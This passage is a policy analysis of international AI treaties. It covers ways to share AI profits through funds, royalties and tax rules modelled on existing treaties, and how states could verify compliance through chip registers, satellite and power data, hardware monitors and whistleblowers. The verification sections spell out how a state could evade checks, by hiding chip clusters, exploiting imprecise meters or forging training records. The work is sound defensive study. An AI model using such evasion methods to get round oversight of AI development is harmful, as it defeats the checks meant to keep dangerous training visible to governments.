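Suppose A ratifies a protocol with the same payment schedule as the Windfall Clause instead of relying on its developer's goodwill. A would have to tax every developer on its territory, including those that would never have signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that investors would prefer companies that had made no promise. That problem would disappear among the treaty's members, but if B stayed outside, investors could still prefer companies there.

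The threshold could also be much lower. Directors can justify a voluntary gift more easily when it is unlikely to fall due, but a legislature can tax a company's current profits or revenue without the company's permission. The company would lose most of the goodwill it might have earned by giving voluntarily, so it would probably lobby harder against the protocol than against the clause.

The drafters would have to decide whether A owes a fixed sum or only what it collects. Suppose the formula sets the sum at $3 billion, but A's courts strike down the tax and A collects nothing. C gets nothing if A has promised only to pass on what it collects, but A's other taxpayers must find the $3 billion if A has promised the sum itself. C will therefore want a fixed sum, while A will want to owe only what it collects. Formulas in existing treaties on taxation and seabed mining could serve as a starting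 point.

A treaty duty might even be harder to enforce than the company's contract. If a developer broke the Windfall Clause, the distributor could sue it in an ordinary court. If A kept the money, C could complain, and perhaps win before an international tribunal, but it could not have the money seized from A's treasury. States are good at collecting money from companies, but the record on aid suggests that they are much less reliable at sending it abroad, so C would do well to ask for the developer to pay the fund directly.

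A developer that had already signed the clause might then have to pay twice. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a well-designed global tax should replace the developer's obligation under the clause but that a badly designed national tax should not, and that an independent body could decide whether a tax qualifies.

### Governments, people or a fund

Yelizarova proposes a "global dividend", a regular payment made directly to every individual, probably from a kind of global sovereign wealth fund (a publicly owned pool of investments). It could begin with the poorest communities and expand as the money grew.

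Some governments already share revenue with their people on a small scale. Alaska typically pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year from its oil revenue, though the state can cut the payment when its budget is short. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects the payments, and children's shares stay in trust until the children are adults.

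Paying everyone in the world would be much harder. The $250.8 billion from the hypothetical $2.4 trillion profit would give each person about $31 a year, and a yearly dividend of $1,000 each would take more than 30 times as much. The same money would give each of the 700 million poorest people about $360, which would change many of their lives. Yelizarova's suggestion to begin with the poorest therefore looks like the only version that would make sense for a long time.

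Direct payments would keep the money away from corrupt officials. But the fund would have to find the recipients, and hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document. C's government may also resent a foreign body that hands out large sums to its citizens and decides who qualifies. Barring recipients from selling their dividends in advance would avoid a problem Russia had in the 1990s, when it gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, which helped to create the oligarchs.

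The case for paying governments is strongest when sharing is meant to make up for lost tax, because C's treasury loses revenue when A's model replaces workers. C's schools and power grid also need large projects that a $31 cheque cannot fund, and governments decide whether to sign the treaty. But ministers might keep the money or spend it on their supporters, so donors would want audits, which C might see as one more foreign condition.

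A permanent fund could keep payments steadier between lean and boom years, and could also buy shares. Dennis and colleagues describe a multilateral version of an "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body buys shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distributes the dividends internationally. If AI took more jobs than expected, the shares would probably be worth more, so the fund would act as a sort of insurance against job losses. C could do some of this alone by having its pension fund buy shares in A's developer, but a poor country has little to invest, and a falling share price would hurt it badly.

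The rule for dividing a fund's money matters as much as the channel. If a fund splits $10 billion equally among 190 countries, each gets about $53 million, which is $5.30 a head in a country of 10 million people and five cents a head in a country of a billion. If it pays by population, both receive about $1.20 a head. Small states would have most of the votes in a conference where each country has one, and could well choose equal shares. A formula based on population and income would send more to the places where poor people live, and the drafters should settle it before there is money to dispute.

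## How existing treaties collect and share money

A formula does little for C unless the money arrives. An AI protocol could copy the payment rules that several treaties already have for offshore oil, seabed minerals, genetic data and vaccines. Governments have also negotiated for over a decade about who may tax multinational companies. Among the treaty funds, only the Montreal Protocol's has paid out large sums, probably in large part because its money comes from governments rather than companies.

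### Governments paying governments

The parties to the Montreal Protocol set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to help poorer members give up ozone-destroying chemicals. Every three years they negotiate a total, and the richer members divide it using the UN scale of assessments, which sets each state's share of the UN's own costs mainly by national income. If the three-year total is $900 million and a country's share is 20%, it owes $60 million a year. Companies don't have to show their accounts to foreigners for this calculation. Governments have paid in roughly $5 billion since 1991, and the budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million.

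The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays only the extra cost of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory in country C needs $3 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, the fund can pay for the equipment, but C gets no share of what foreign chemical companies earn from selling the substitute. A similar fund would therefore be a good way to finance C's AI regulator, but a poor way to replace the tax C loses when an AI system takes over work from its call centres.

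The high seas biodiversity agreement, in force since January 2026, also begins with government money. It covers genetic material that researchers collect in waters beyond any country's control, such as a deep-sea microbe that leads to a drug. Each developed party must pay into a special fund half of what it owes towards the agreement's running costs, so one that owes $2 million pays another $1 million into the fund. Nobody can calculate these payments until the first conference of the parties, due by January 2027, adopts the budget, so the fund has no track record yet. The conference can later switch to payments based on a percentage of product sales, though any party may delay that change for itself by up to four years.

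An AI treaty could start the same way. In the first year, country A's government would pay an amount set by a simple formula while negotiators worked out how to measure AI profits.

### A percentage of production

A coastal state controls seabed resources up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and further out where its continental shelf extends beyond that limit. Article 82 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a state that exploits oil or minerals beyond the limit to pay a percentage of the value of production at each site. The state pays nothing for the first five years of production and 1% in the sixth. The rate then rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year, and stays there. A developing country that is a net importer of a mineral pays nothing on it.

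The money goes to the International Seabed Authority, which must divide it fairly among the parties, with particular regard to the poorest and landlocked countries. The payment formula is precise, but no state is known to have paid anything in the 32 years since the convention entered into force. Companies have mostly found oil closer to shore. The Bay du Nord project, about 500 km off Newfoundland, could lead to the first payments, but only after five years of production.

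Even the area the rule covers is partly unsettled. Coastal states are supposed to deposit charts showing where their outer shelf ends, and 20 members had done so by the end of March 2026, according to the International Seabed Authority (2026). An AI treaty would need a similar boundary between AI revenue and a company's other revenue.

The free years would also need to change. They make sense for an oil field that produces for decades, but a frontier model may bring in most of its revenue within a year. If the treaty treated every model as a new site, A's developer would replace each one long before the sixth year and never owe anything. The treaty would have to count the free years once for the whole company.

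The convention declares seabed minerals beyond every country's continental shelf to be the common heritage of mankind, and companies that mine them would pay the Authority directly. The Authority has collected no royalties because nobody has mined there commercially. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes deep-sea mining as an activity never undertaken before and shows that governments were still negotiating the rules for it.

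The rules for sharing the royalties are further behind. *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* reports that the Authority's finance committee released its first draft framework only in 2024, decades after diplomats first discussed the idea. Early income would go first to the Authority's running costs and to compensation for developing countries that lose mineral sales. Negotiators currently favour a Common Heritage Fund for research and training over direct payments to states, and critics object that this abandons the original aim of reducing inequality. Both points matter to C, because a promised share of "proceeds" may cover only what remains after the institution's own costs, and may be provided as training instead of money.

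### Charging companies for what they use

Governments created the Cali Fund under the Convention on Biological Diversity, and it began operating in February 2025. They ask large companies in industries such as medicines, cosmetics and plant breeding, as well as AI services that work with genetic data, to contribute 1% of their yearly profit or 0.1% of their revenue. The argument for the fund is much like Yelizarova's argument for an AI dividend. Companies that profit from a common stock of data, here the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in free databases, should give something back.

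The designers of the UN biodiversity fund mentioned the possibility of raising $1 billion a year. By October 2026 it had collected $7,085 from three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026) shows that in the previous year one company, TierraViva AI, paid in $1,000, the money earned $7 in interest, and the administrator took a $10 fee.

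The total seems to be tiny mainly because contributions are voluntary. Juliette Landry, of the French think tank IDDRI, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. A campaigner AFP interviewed knew of no country that had passed, or even proposed, a law rewarding contributions. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend the money, and they worry about paying twice if a national government refuses to recognise the fund's certificate. The drug industry's federation says the fund misunderstands how researchers use genetic data.

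Governments discussed fixes at a summit in Armenia in October. The summit president's draft decision, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, did not make payment compulsory and kept the rates "indicative". It supported issuing yearly certificates to companies that pay and asked for a study of other ways to charge, including by product or service.

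The Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025, is meant to secure firmer commitments. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would supply the WHO with 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Manufacturers would also make yearly cash payments, but governments have not agreed on the amount.

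These terms depend on an annex that governments have yet to finish, and the agreement cannot open for signature without it. In May 2026 governments extended their deadline by a year, and in November they repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) attributes much of the delay to a dispute about contracts. More than 80 states, many of them African, want anyone who receives a pathogen to have an enforceable duty from the start to share benefits. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that such duties would slow early research, burden small companies and lead scientists to get their samples elsewhere.

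To get around this dispute, Love (2026) proposes in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that governments impose the duty when they authorise a vaccine. He argues that a government can rarely prove which sample or sequence a manufacturer used, and that the manufacturer can often find another source, but that it cannot sell its vaccine without permission.

Love's reasoning carries over to AI quite well. C would struggle to prove that A's developer trained a model on newspapers from C, and the developer could leave those newspapers out next time. But the developer needs contracts and invoices to sell to hospitals and banks in C, and C can see those. The argument is weaker if C's market is so small that the developer would rather leave than pay, so a group of countries would do better than C alone.

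### Amount A: moving the right to tax

Taxation is the most developed way of charging at the point of sale, but under an old rule in most tax treaties, C can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Facebook, which has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there. A's developer could likewise sell to every bank in C over the internet and pay no profit tax there.

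In October 2021, 136 countries agreed on a plan, negotiated through the OECD, that would have loosened this rule for the largest companies. The part called Amount A would apply to groups of companies with yearly revenue above €20 billion and profit above 10% of revenue. The countries where a group's customers live would gain the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that 10%, divided in proportion to sales. The group's home country, or any other country where it had booked the profit, would have to give up tax on the same amount so that the profit wasn't taxed twice.

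Amount A has moved no taxing rights so far. It needed a treaty, and the 2023 draft required ratification by at least 30 states holding 600 of 999 points. The points reflected where the affected companies had their headquarters. The United States had 486 and all other countries together had 513, so the treaty could not enter into force without approval from Congress. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States. In late October 2026, governments asked the OECD to plan further work on the subject, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

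An AI treaty with a similar threshold would give A the same veto. The drafters could avoid this by letting the payment rules take effect among the countries that ratify them, but without A there would be much less profit to share.

### A minimum tax that other states can collect

The other part of the 2021 plan, the global minimum tax, has raised money. It applies to groups with yearly revenue above €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15% on their profits in every country. It needs no treaty because each government puts the same model rules into its own law.

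Suppose A's developer books $10 billion of profit in H, a small tax haven where it has a subsidiary but hardly any staff. H taxes the profit at 5%, or $500 million. The 15% minimum would be $1.5 billion, so $1 billion is missing. (The real calculation allows a deduction for staff and buildings.) H may collect the missing $1 billion through a domestic top-up tax. If H doesn't, A may collect it from the parent company. If A doesn't either, other countries where the group has employees and property may divide it among themselves.

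The system works because another country would collect the tax if H didn't. The developer would have to pay the $1 billion either way, so H gains nothing by leaving it to another treasury. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term. Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026) reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large windfalls.

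The minimum tax is effective at collecting revenue but disappointing as a way to share it. It limits how much a company gains by moving its profits, but leaves most of the revenue with the places that attracted those profits. C has thousands of the developer's customers but no employees or buildings, so it gets nothing whether H, A or another country collects the tax.

### The exemption for American companies

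The United States never adopted the model rules, and it objected to other governments collecting tax from American companies on profits earned elsewhere. In 2025, Congress was preparing a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did so. Congress dropped the tax in June, when the G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups. On 5 January 2026, 147 countries and territories accepted the "side-by-side" arrangement that put the exemption into effect, and the United States was the only country that qualified at the time, according to the accounting network RSM.

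Under the arrangement, only H can collect a top-up on the profits an American group makes there. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that American groups are exempt from both the rule for collecting from parent companies and the rule that lets other countries divide what is left, on the grounds that American law already taxes foreign profits enough. But the American minimum tax on foreign profits lets a company average its high-tax and low-tax countries together, so a profit that H barely taxes may attract little extra tax in the United States.

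If A is the United States and H keeps its domestic top-up tax, H still collects the full $1 billion because, as the law firm Weil notes, the exemption does not switch off these domestic taxes. But if H repeals its top-up tax, no foreign government can collect the money instead. This gives H a new reason to offer American companies a lower rate, and any that accept will put pressure on the others to follow. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes a renewed commitment to domestic top-up taxes as part of what other governments got in return for the exemption, but that commitment discourages repeal less than the prospect of another government collecting the tax.

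Judging by the Irish forecast from December 2026, the havens seem to be keeping their top-ups so far. Speck asks whether they will compete through tax incentives instead. Such competition would be harder to spot, since H could collect $1 billion in tax and return $800 million as a research grant.

This precedent is rather discouraging for an AI treaty. The US government won an exemption from a tax that mostly concerned industries other than AI, and it would probably fight harder over AI because the leading developers are American.

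### The UN talks

Many poorer countries felt that the OECD process served its richer members, and they have taken the issue to the United Nations. Governments there are negotiating a framework convention on international tax cooperation, together with an early protocol on taxing services that companies sell across borders. Negotiating the two together should appeal to C, because the payment rules would not come years after the general duties. The United States left the talks in February 2025. The others could adopt a text in 2027, according to Human Rights Watch.

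African governments have proposed that a country should be able to tax a company wherever customers pay for and use its services, even if the company has no office there. Such a tax could cover chatbot subscriptions. A new convention would not automatically replace the thousands of existing tax treaties. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some states support a duty to renegotiate them, but that duty could not bind the United States unless it joined the convention.

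Some countries have taxed foreign digital companies on their own. In 2021, Kenya introduced a 1.5% tax on foreign companies' digital sales. It raised only $5 million in 2024, and Kenya replaced it with a tax at an effective rate of 3%. Human Rights Watch reports combined receipts of $12 million in the most recent fiscal year. It blames the low figures on weak enforcement against companies abroad, and says that pressure from the United States has made other countries withdraw similar taxes.

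### One AI company under three formulas

Suppose A's developer now has yearly revenue of $200 billion and profit of $60 billion. None of the existing rules was written for such a company, so the table only applies their formulas to these figures. For Article 82, it uses the company's revenue as the value of production.

| Formula | Calculation | Result | What changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 82, first five years | 0% of revenue | Nothing | Nothing |
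| Article 82, sixth year | 1% of $200 billion | $2 billion | Cash from A's government |
| Article 82, twelfth year onwards | 7% of $200 billion | $14 billion | Cash from A's government |
| Cali Fund, by revenue | 0.1% of $200 billion | $200 million | Cash from the company, if it volunteers |
| Cali Fund, by profit | 1% of $60 billion | $600 million | Cash from the company, if it volunteers |
| Amount A | 25% of the $40 billion above a 10% margin | $10 billion | The right to tax that profit |

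The $10 billion under Amount A is profit that countries may tax, so they would receive only the tax on it, whereas the $14 billion under Article 82 is the payment itself. Suppose every country taxes profit at 20% and 60% of the developer's customers live outside A. The other countries could then tax $6 billion and collect $1.2 billion. A would give up the same $1.2 billion, so the developer's total tax bill would not change. At full rates, Article 82 would therefore bring other countries nearly 12 times as much cash as Amount A.

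Article 82 would also be much harder on the developer if A passed the cost on. At the top rate of 7%, the developer would pay 23% of this year's profit. It would still owe $3.5 billion in the lean year described earlier, when it had revenue of $50 billion and made a loss, whereas Amount A would reallocate nothing that year. A company that can choose its base under the Cali Fund will pay on revenue in a good year and on profit in a bad one.

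C would collect more from a levy on sales than from Amount A. Suppose C buys $200 million of the developer's services, or 0.1% of the developer's sales. Amount A would let C tax $10 million of profit and collect $2 million. A levy on sales at Kenya's rate of 3% would collect $6 million from the same purchases, although C's own companies would probably bear some of that through higher prices. Countries that accepted Amount A would have had to withdraw such levies, which helps to explain why Kenya and Nigeria refused to join the 2021 deal.

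### Who may tax, and whose accounts to trust

A's tax office is the best placed to collect, because the developer's head office, bank accounts and records are in A. C can more easily see what its own people buy. It would make sense for A to collect from the company and for the treaty to fix how much goes to C. The treaty could also let the other members collect if A fails to, a safeguard based on the minimum tax.

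*An international plan for sustainable development* (Fabre, Arezki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this safeguard that would suit C better. Willing countries would form a union that shares revenue from new taxes and acts as a "tax collector of last resort". If a country inside or outside the union taxed a multinational below the agreed minimum, the union would demand a share of the missing tax proportional to the company's activities in member countries. Suppose B stays out and undertaxes its developer by $2 billion, and 30% of the developer's activities are in member countries. The union would demand $600 million, under threat of measures against the company, and would pass the money to poorer countries instead of leaving it with whoever collected it. American companies have just won an exemption from a very similar rule, so B would surely ask for one too.

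Whoever collects must also stop developers from shifting profits elsewhere. The easiest way for a developer to do this is to sell the ownership of its models to a subsidiary in H and then pay that subsidiary to use them. A fee of $30 billion a year would cut the profit in A from $60 billion to $30 billion, even if no engineers moved. Amount A, like the Windfall Clause, would have counted the profits of the whole group, so the fee would have made no difference.

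Group accounts create a different problem when AI is only part of the business. A company that sells advertising, phones and AI could argue that a treaty on AI should count only its AI profits. It would then have an incentive to assign shared costs to the AI division. If that division has revenue of $50 billion and a profit of $20 billion, moving $15 billion of data centre costs onto its books cuts the profit to $5 billion, or 10% of revenue, leaving no excess profit. Amount A mostly avoided such arguments by using figures for the entire group. An AI treaty could do the same for groups that earn, say, more than half their revenue from AI, and charge other groups only on their AI sales.

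The largest multinationals must file a yearly report of their income, tax and signs of real activity in each country. Governments exchange these reports, which help tax authorities check where the companies put their profits. The OECD's *Country-by‑Country Reporting* (2026) reviewed how 142 jurisdictions apply the system. The review covers whether each government has the necessary laws, exchanges the reports, keeps them confidential and uses them properly, but not whether the companies' figures are right.

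A's partners would see in the reports that the developer earns $10 billion in H with 12 employees, which would give them good reason to question it. But C receives the reports only if it has an exchange agreement and can keep the data secret, and many poor countries do not qualify. The treaty could therefore give every recipient country access through a shared audit office. Under Amount A, a company's home tax authority would have checked the calculation first, and a panel would have settled other countries' objections. The result would have bound all of them. C could probably accept this arrangement if it had a seat on the panel.

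The auditors would also have to find out where the customers are. Developers often sell their models through cloud companies. When a bank in C uses a model this way, the developer sees only the cloud company, a large customer in A. The treaty would need to require the cloud company, which knows who the user is, to report sales by country. Otherwise, C's share under a sales-based formula could be close to zero.

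### Dividing the pool

For most of the shared money, Fabre and colleagues have each country pay 1% of its gross national income, roughly what its people and companies earn in a year, into a common pool. The pool pays out the same amount for every person in the member countries. If every country joined, the average yearly income of about $13,500 per person would produce a payment of $135 per person.

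Suppose C has 20 million people and a national income of $100 billion, or $5,000 per person. C pays in $1 billion and receives $2.7 billion, a net gain of $1.7 billion, or 1.7% of its income. A country with an income of $80,000 per person pays $800 per person and gets $135 back. Fabre and colleagues estimate that the pool would be worth 14.3% of national income to the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 4.3% to India. It would cost the United States 0.8% and barely affect China, where incomes are close to the world average. Adding a share of a wealth tax would raise the total flow from richer to poorer countries to $768 billion a year.

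The plan addresses climate and poverty with money from taxes on wealth, carbon, financial transactions and profits. AI profits would make a much smaller pool. C has about 0.24% of the world's people, so if the developer's $14 billion under Article 82 were shared equally per person, C would get about $34 million. If the $200 million from the Cali formula were shared the same way, C would get less than $500,000. C's ministers may conclude that a small percentage of everyone's income is worth more to them than a large percentage of one industry's profit, at least until AI profits are many times larger.

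Payment by population is easy to check and hard to manipulate. Other formulas are meant to match money to need or merit. The draft decision on the Cali Fund would set aside half the money for indigenous peoples and local communities. The other half would go to developing countries, with 20% of that half divided equally, 10% according to income and 70% by an index of biodiversity. If the fund held $150 million, the level at which the draft would allow the first payments, the equally divided portion would be $15 million, or about $100,000 for each of 150 countries. Contributions so far would have to grow about 21,000-fold to reach $150 million.

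An AI treaty has no obvious counterpart to the biodiversity index. The number of jobs that AI has replaced would fit the argument about compensation, but economists cannot yet agree on that number even for the United States, and every government would have a reason to exaggerate it. A formula based on population and income still looks like a better starting point.

The drafters must then decide whether to attach conditions to the money. Under Fabre and colleagues' plan, each government chooses its own programmes, but an international agency must approve them and check that the money goes only to public services, social protection and sustainable infrastructure. If a government breaks these conditions, an agency takes over the funds and spends them for the population.

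The Multilateral Fund ties its payments to the phase-out its treaty requires. It typically releases a country's money in instalments, after independent checks that the country has kept within its limits, and it can reduce later payments if the country has not. An AI fund could likewise pay for C's regulator in stages as the regulator hired staff and began inspections. Withholding compensation for lost tax because the regulator had fallen behind would make less sense, since the people who lost their jobs have no control over it.

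The Montreal Protocol also includes the reverse condition, under which poorer members' compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation". If a poorer member cannot meet its limits because the money has not come, it may notify the secretariat, and the other members cannot open a non-compliance case against it until the parties have met to decide what to do. C should ask for the same clause, since it would otherwise have to keep enforcing safety rules while A decided whether to pay.

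## Checking that states and companies keep the rules

A fund can withhold money, and customs officers can turn back goods, only after somebody finds out that a country has broken the rules. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether countries are keeping the rules. Doubts about verification can also stop a treaty before it starts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause too.

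### Three questions

Suppose A reports that its developer released four frontier models last year and had all of them tested. B will want to know whether A's regulator enforces the law, whether the developer did what it declared, and whether anyone in A is training a frontier model in secret.

B can judge the regulator from records of its past decisions. To judge the developer, B needs evidence from the company's computers, for instance that the model on sale is the one the testers examined. Neither kind of evidence will reveal a secret project in another building, so B also has to know where the chips are.

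Iraq showed that inspections of what a state declares can miss what it does in secret. In the 1980s, its declared nuclear material passed regular international inspections while its scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors learned the extent of the work only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a determined violator will cheat wherever detection is least likely. For example, if a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a faked test but a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the violator will build the data centre, and the chance of catching the violation will be 20%.

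Researchers have not studied the three questions equally. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. Its own analysis leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is what B most needs to know under a treaty that relies on national regulators.

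*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, is the newest study of the two countries. It examines how governments can turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that others can check. For example, instead of claiming that its models are safe, which nobody can check, a country could claim that an accredited tester ran twelve named tests on a particular model before 1 March. The study describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It concludes that some methods are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with authorities and companies.

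Diplomacy is at an earlier stage. After talks in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to keep discussing AI safety and have proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). This would be useful in a crisis, but each government would be reporting on itself. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington also use the talks to prepare verification measures.

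The table gives a rough judgement of how soon each method could start and what it would expose.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review of regulators | Whether a state enforces its law | Now | Regulators' case files |
| Evaluators inside companies | Whether a developer tests its models | Now, but skilled staff are scarce | Model weights and training methods |
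| Chip registers | Who has the chips, and where | About a year for some checks on exports | Owners and locations |
| Data centre inspections | How many chips a site holds, and which kinds | Now, if the host agrees | Layout and equipment |
| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared sites | Now | Electricity customers' records |
| Checks in or beside chips | What the chips compute | Probably several years | Models and data, if the checks leak |
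| Protection for whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | Soon after states pass laws | Whatever the employee knows |

### Regulators and evaluators

Reviews of A's regulator could work like those of bribery laws and aviation regulators. Reviewers could choose two AI models at random from A's list and ask for the complete file on each. They would notice a missing test, or an inspector who approves everything within a day, but could miss false data that the developer gave the regulator.

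Baker and colleagues also suggest looking at who finds a violation first, since a government should normally notice one on its own territory before foreigners do. If state A reports a breach by its own developer, its regulator is probably working. If state B discovers the breach before A does, and A could hardly have missed it, A was either careless or complicit.

An evaluator inside the company can examine the model itself. Software can compute a short code, called a fingerprint, from the model's weights, and changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The evaluator can record the fingerprint of the tested model and compare it with that of the model on the company's servers. Developers update their models often, so the treaty would have to define how large a change requires a new test. The evaluator sees only what the company shows, and A and B may not trust each other's evaluators.

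### Counting chips

A chip register would list each advanced AI chip, its owner and its location from the factory onwards. This is practical because few suppliers make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. If B makes its own chips, inspectors would also have to watch B's factories.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to check whether exported chips stay where they should, whether the buyers are legitimate and whether anyone uses the chips for prohibited purposes. The US government, exporters or accredited auditors could do the checking. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

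Chips already sold are harder to register. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of these are probably in ordinary businesses and universities, but 1% of the million would be enough for a cluster of 10,000 chips.

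Inspectors can then visit the declared data centres, compare serial numbers with the register and put seals and cameras on the equipment. If the register lists 50,000 chips and they count 42,000, the operator has to explain where the other 8,000 are. But inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

### Finding a hidden site

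AI chips produce a lot of heat, so inspectors can look for cooling equipment in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of clusters in H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling machinery that looks too large for the building. A site with 1,000 can use the same coolers as a supermarket or a hospital, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every site below that.

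Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre, unlike most offices, uses nearly the same power at three in the morning as at noon, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The utility also has to cooperate before anyone can see the records.

The calculation below shows what an undetected cluster could do. It assumes that each H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice.

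| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, could therefore perform 10^26 operations in under a year. By Kaplan's account of Anthropic's recent models, that is enough to advance the frontier. A real project would also need chips for experiments and failed attempts, so it would probably be larger and easier to see. But these detection limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although 100,000 would be difficult. They also warn that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study using public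 images, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

### Seeing what the chips compute

Baker and colleagues, in a working paper for the research organisation RAND, describe two ways to monitor the computation itself. One uses security features inside the chip, such as secure boot, which lets the chip run only approved system software. That software could then sign a record of every job, including which code and data produced which model. This would give the clearest view of what a developer did.

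It also requires A to trust security features in chips that B may have designed, or the reverse, and such features have a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculated that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and companies have bought many more chips since.

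The other way is to attach separate devices that both countries can inspect and that also work with existing chips. Some would record samples of the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* develops such a method, but somebody must still compare the raw evidence it produces with the developer's declarations.

The verifier can make that comparison by repeating parts of the work. Suppose A's developer declares a training run and hands over 1,000 saved stages of it. The verifier picks 20 stages at random, repeats the training from each one to the next and checks whether the results roughly match. If a tenth of the stages are false, the verifier has an 88% chance of picking at least one of them. A developer might still invent stages that pass the check, and researchers have not fully solved that problem.

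Power meters could show whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did, but only if the meters are precise enough. If a data centre has 100,000 H100s and the meters are accurate to within 10%, the operator could hide the work of 10,000 chips. In 90 days, at the speed assumed above, those chips would perform 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU's threshold. Better accuracy might require making and installing millions of devices, one on every chip.

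Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date. They expect that a determined state could get around both kinds of device until research makes substantial progress. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to start without these devices.

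Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, stress that physical inspection of data centres can often replace verification methods that don't exist yet. If a government refuses to let inspectors in, it and its partners will have to wait for better devices.

### People who know

A large violation stays secret only if many people keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 200 people who know about a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%.

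The chances are not really independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and watch them all. An engineer in B who tells A's inspectors about a secret project may also go to prison for treason. Baker and colleagues propose anonymous channels, financial rewards, and regular in-person meetings where employees can talk to foreign inspectors without having to seek them out. Staff would see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and could report any that are false. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their answers.

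These methods need no new hardware, so they are the best ones to start with. They may get weaker as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people who could talk about it. Workers would still have to build the data centre and connect the power, and they could talk too.

### Secrecy against transparency

A model's weights are worth billions of dollars and fit on a few hard drives, so an inspector who could copy them would be a greater danger to the inspected state than many of the violations the inspection is meant to find. The state testing the model also has a reason to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who sees them in advance can train the model to pass.

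Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both countries have verified. Country A would send in its encrypted model, and country B its encrypted tests. The computers would run the tests and release only the result. In one arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, B supplies and secures the computers, while A controls the building, blocks radio signals and searches everyone who leaves. Each side can take apart randomly chosen devices to look for hidden functions.

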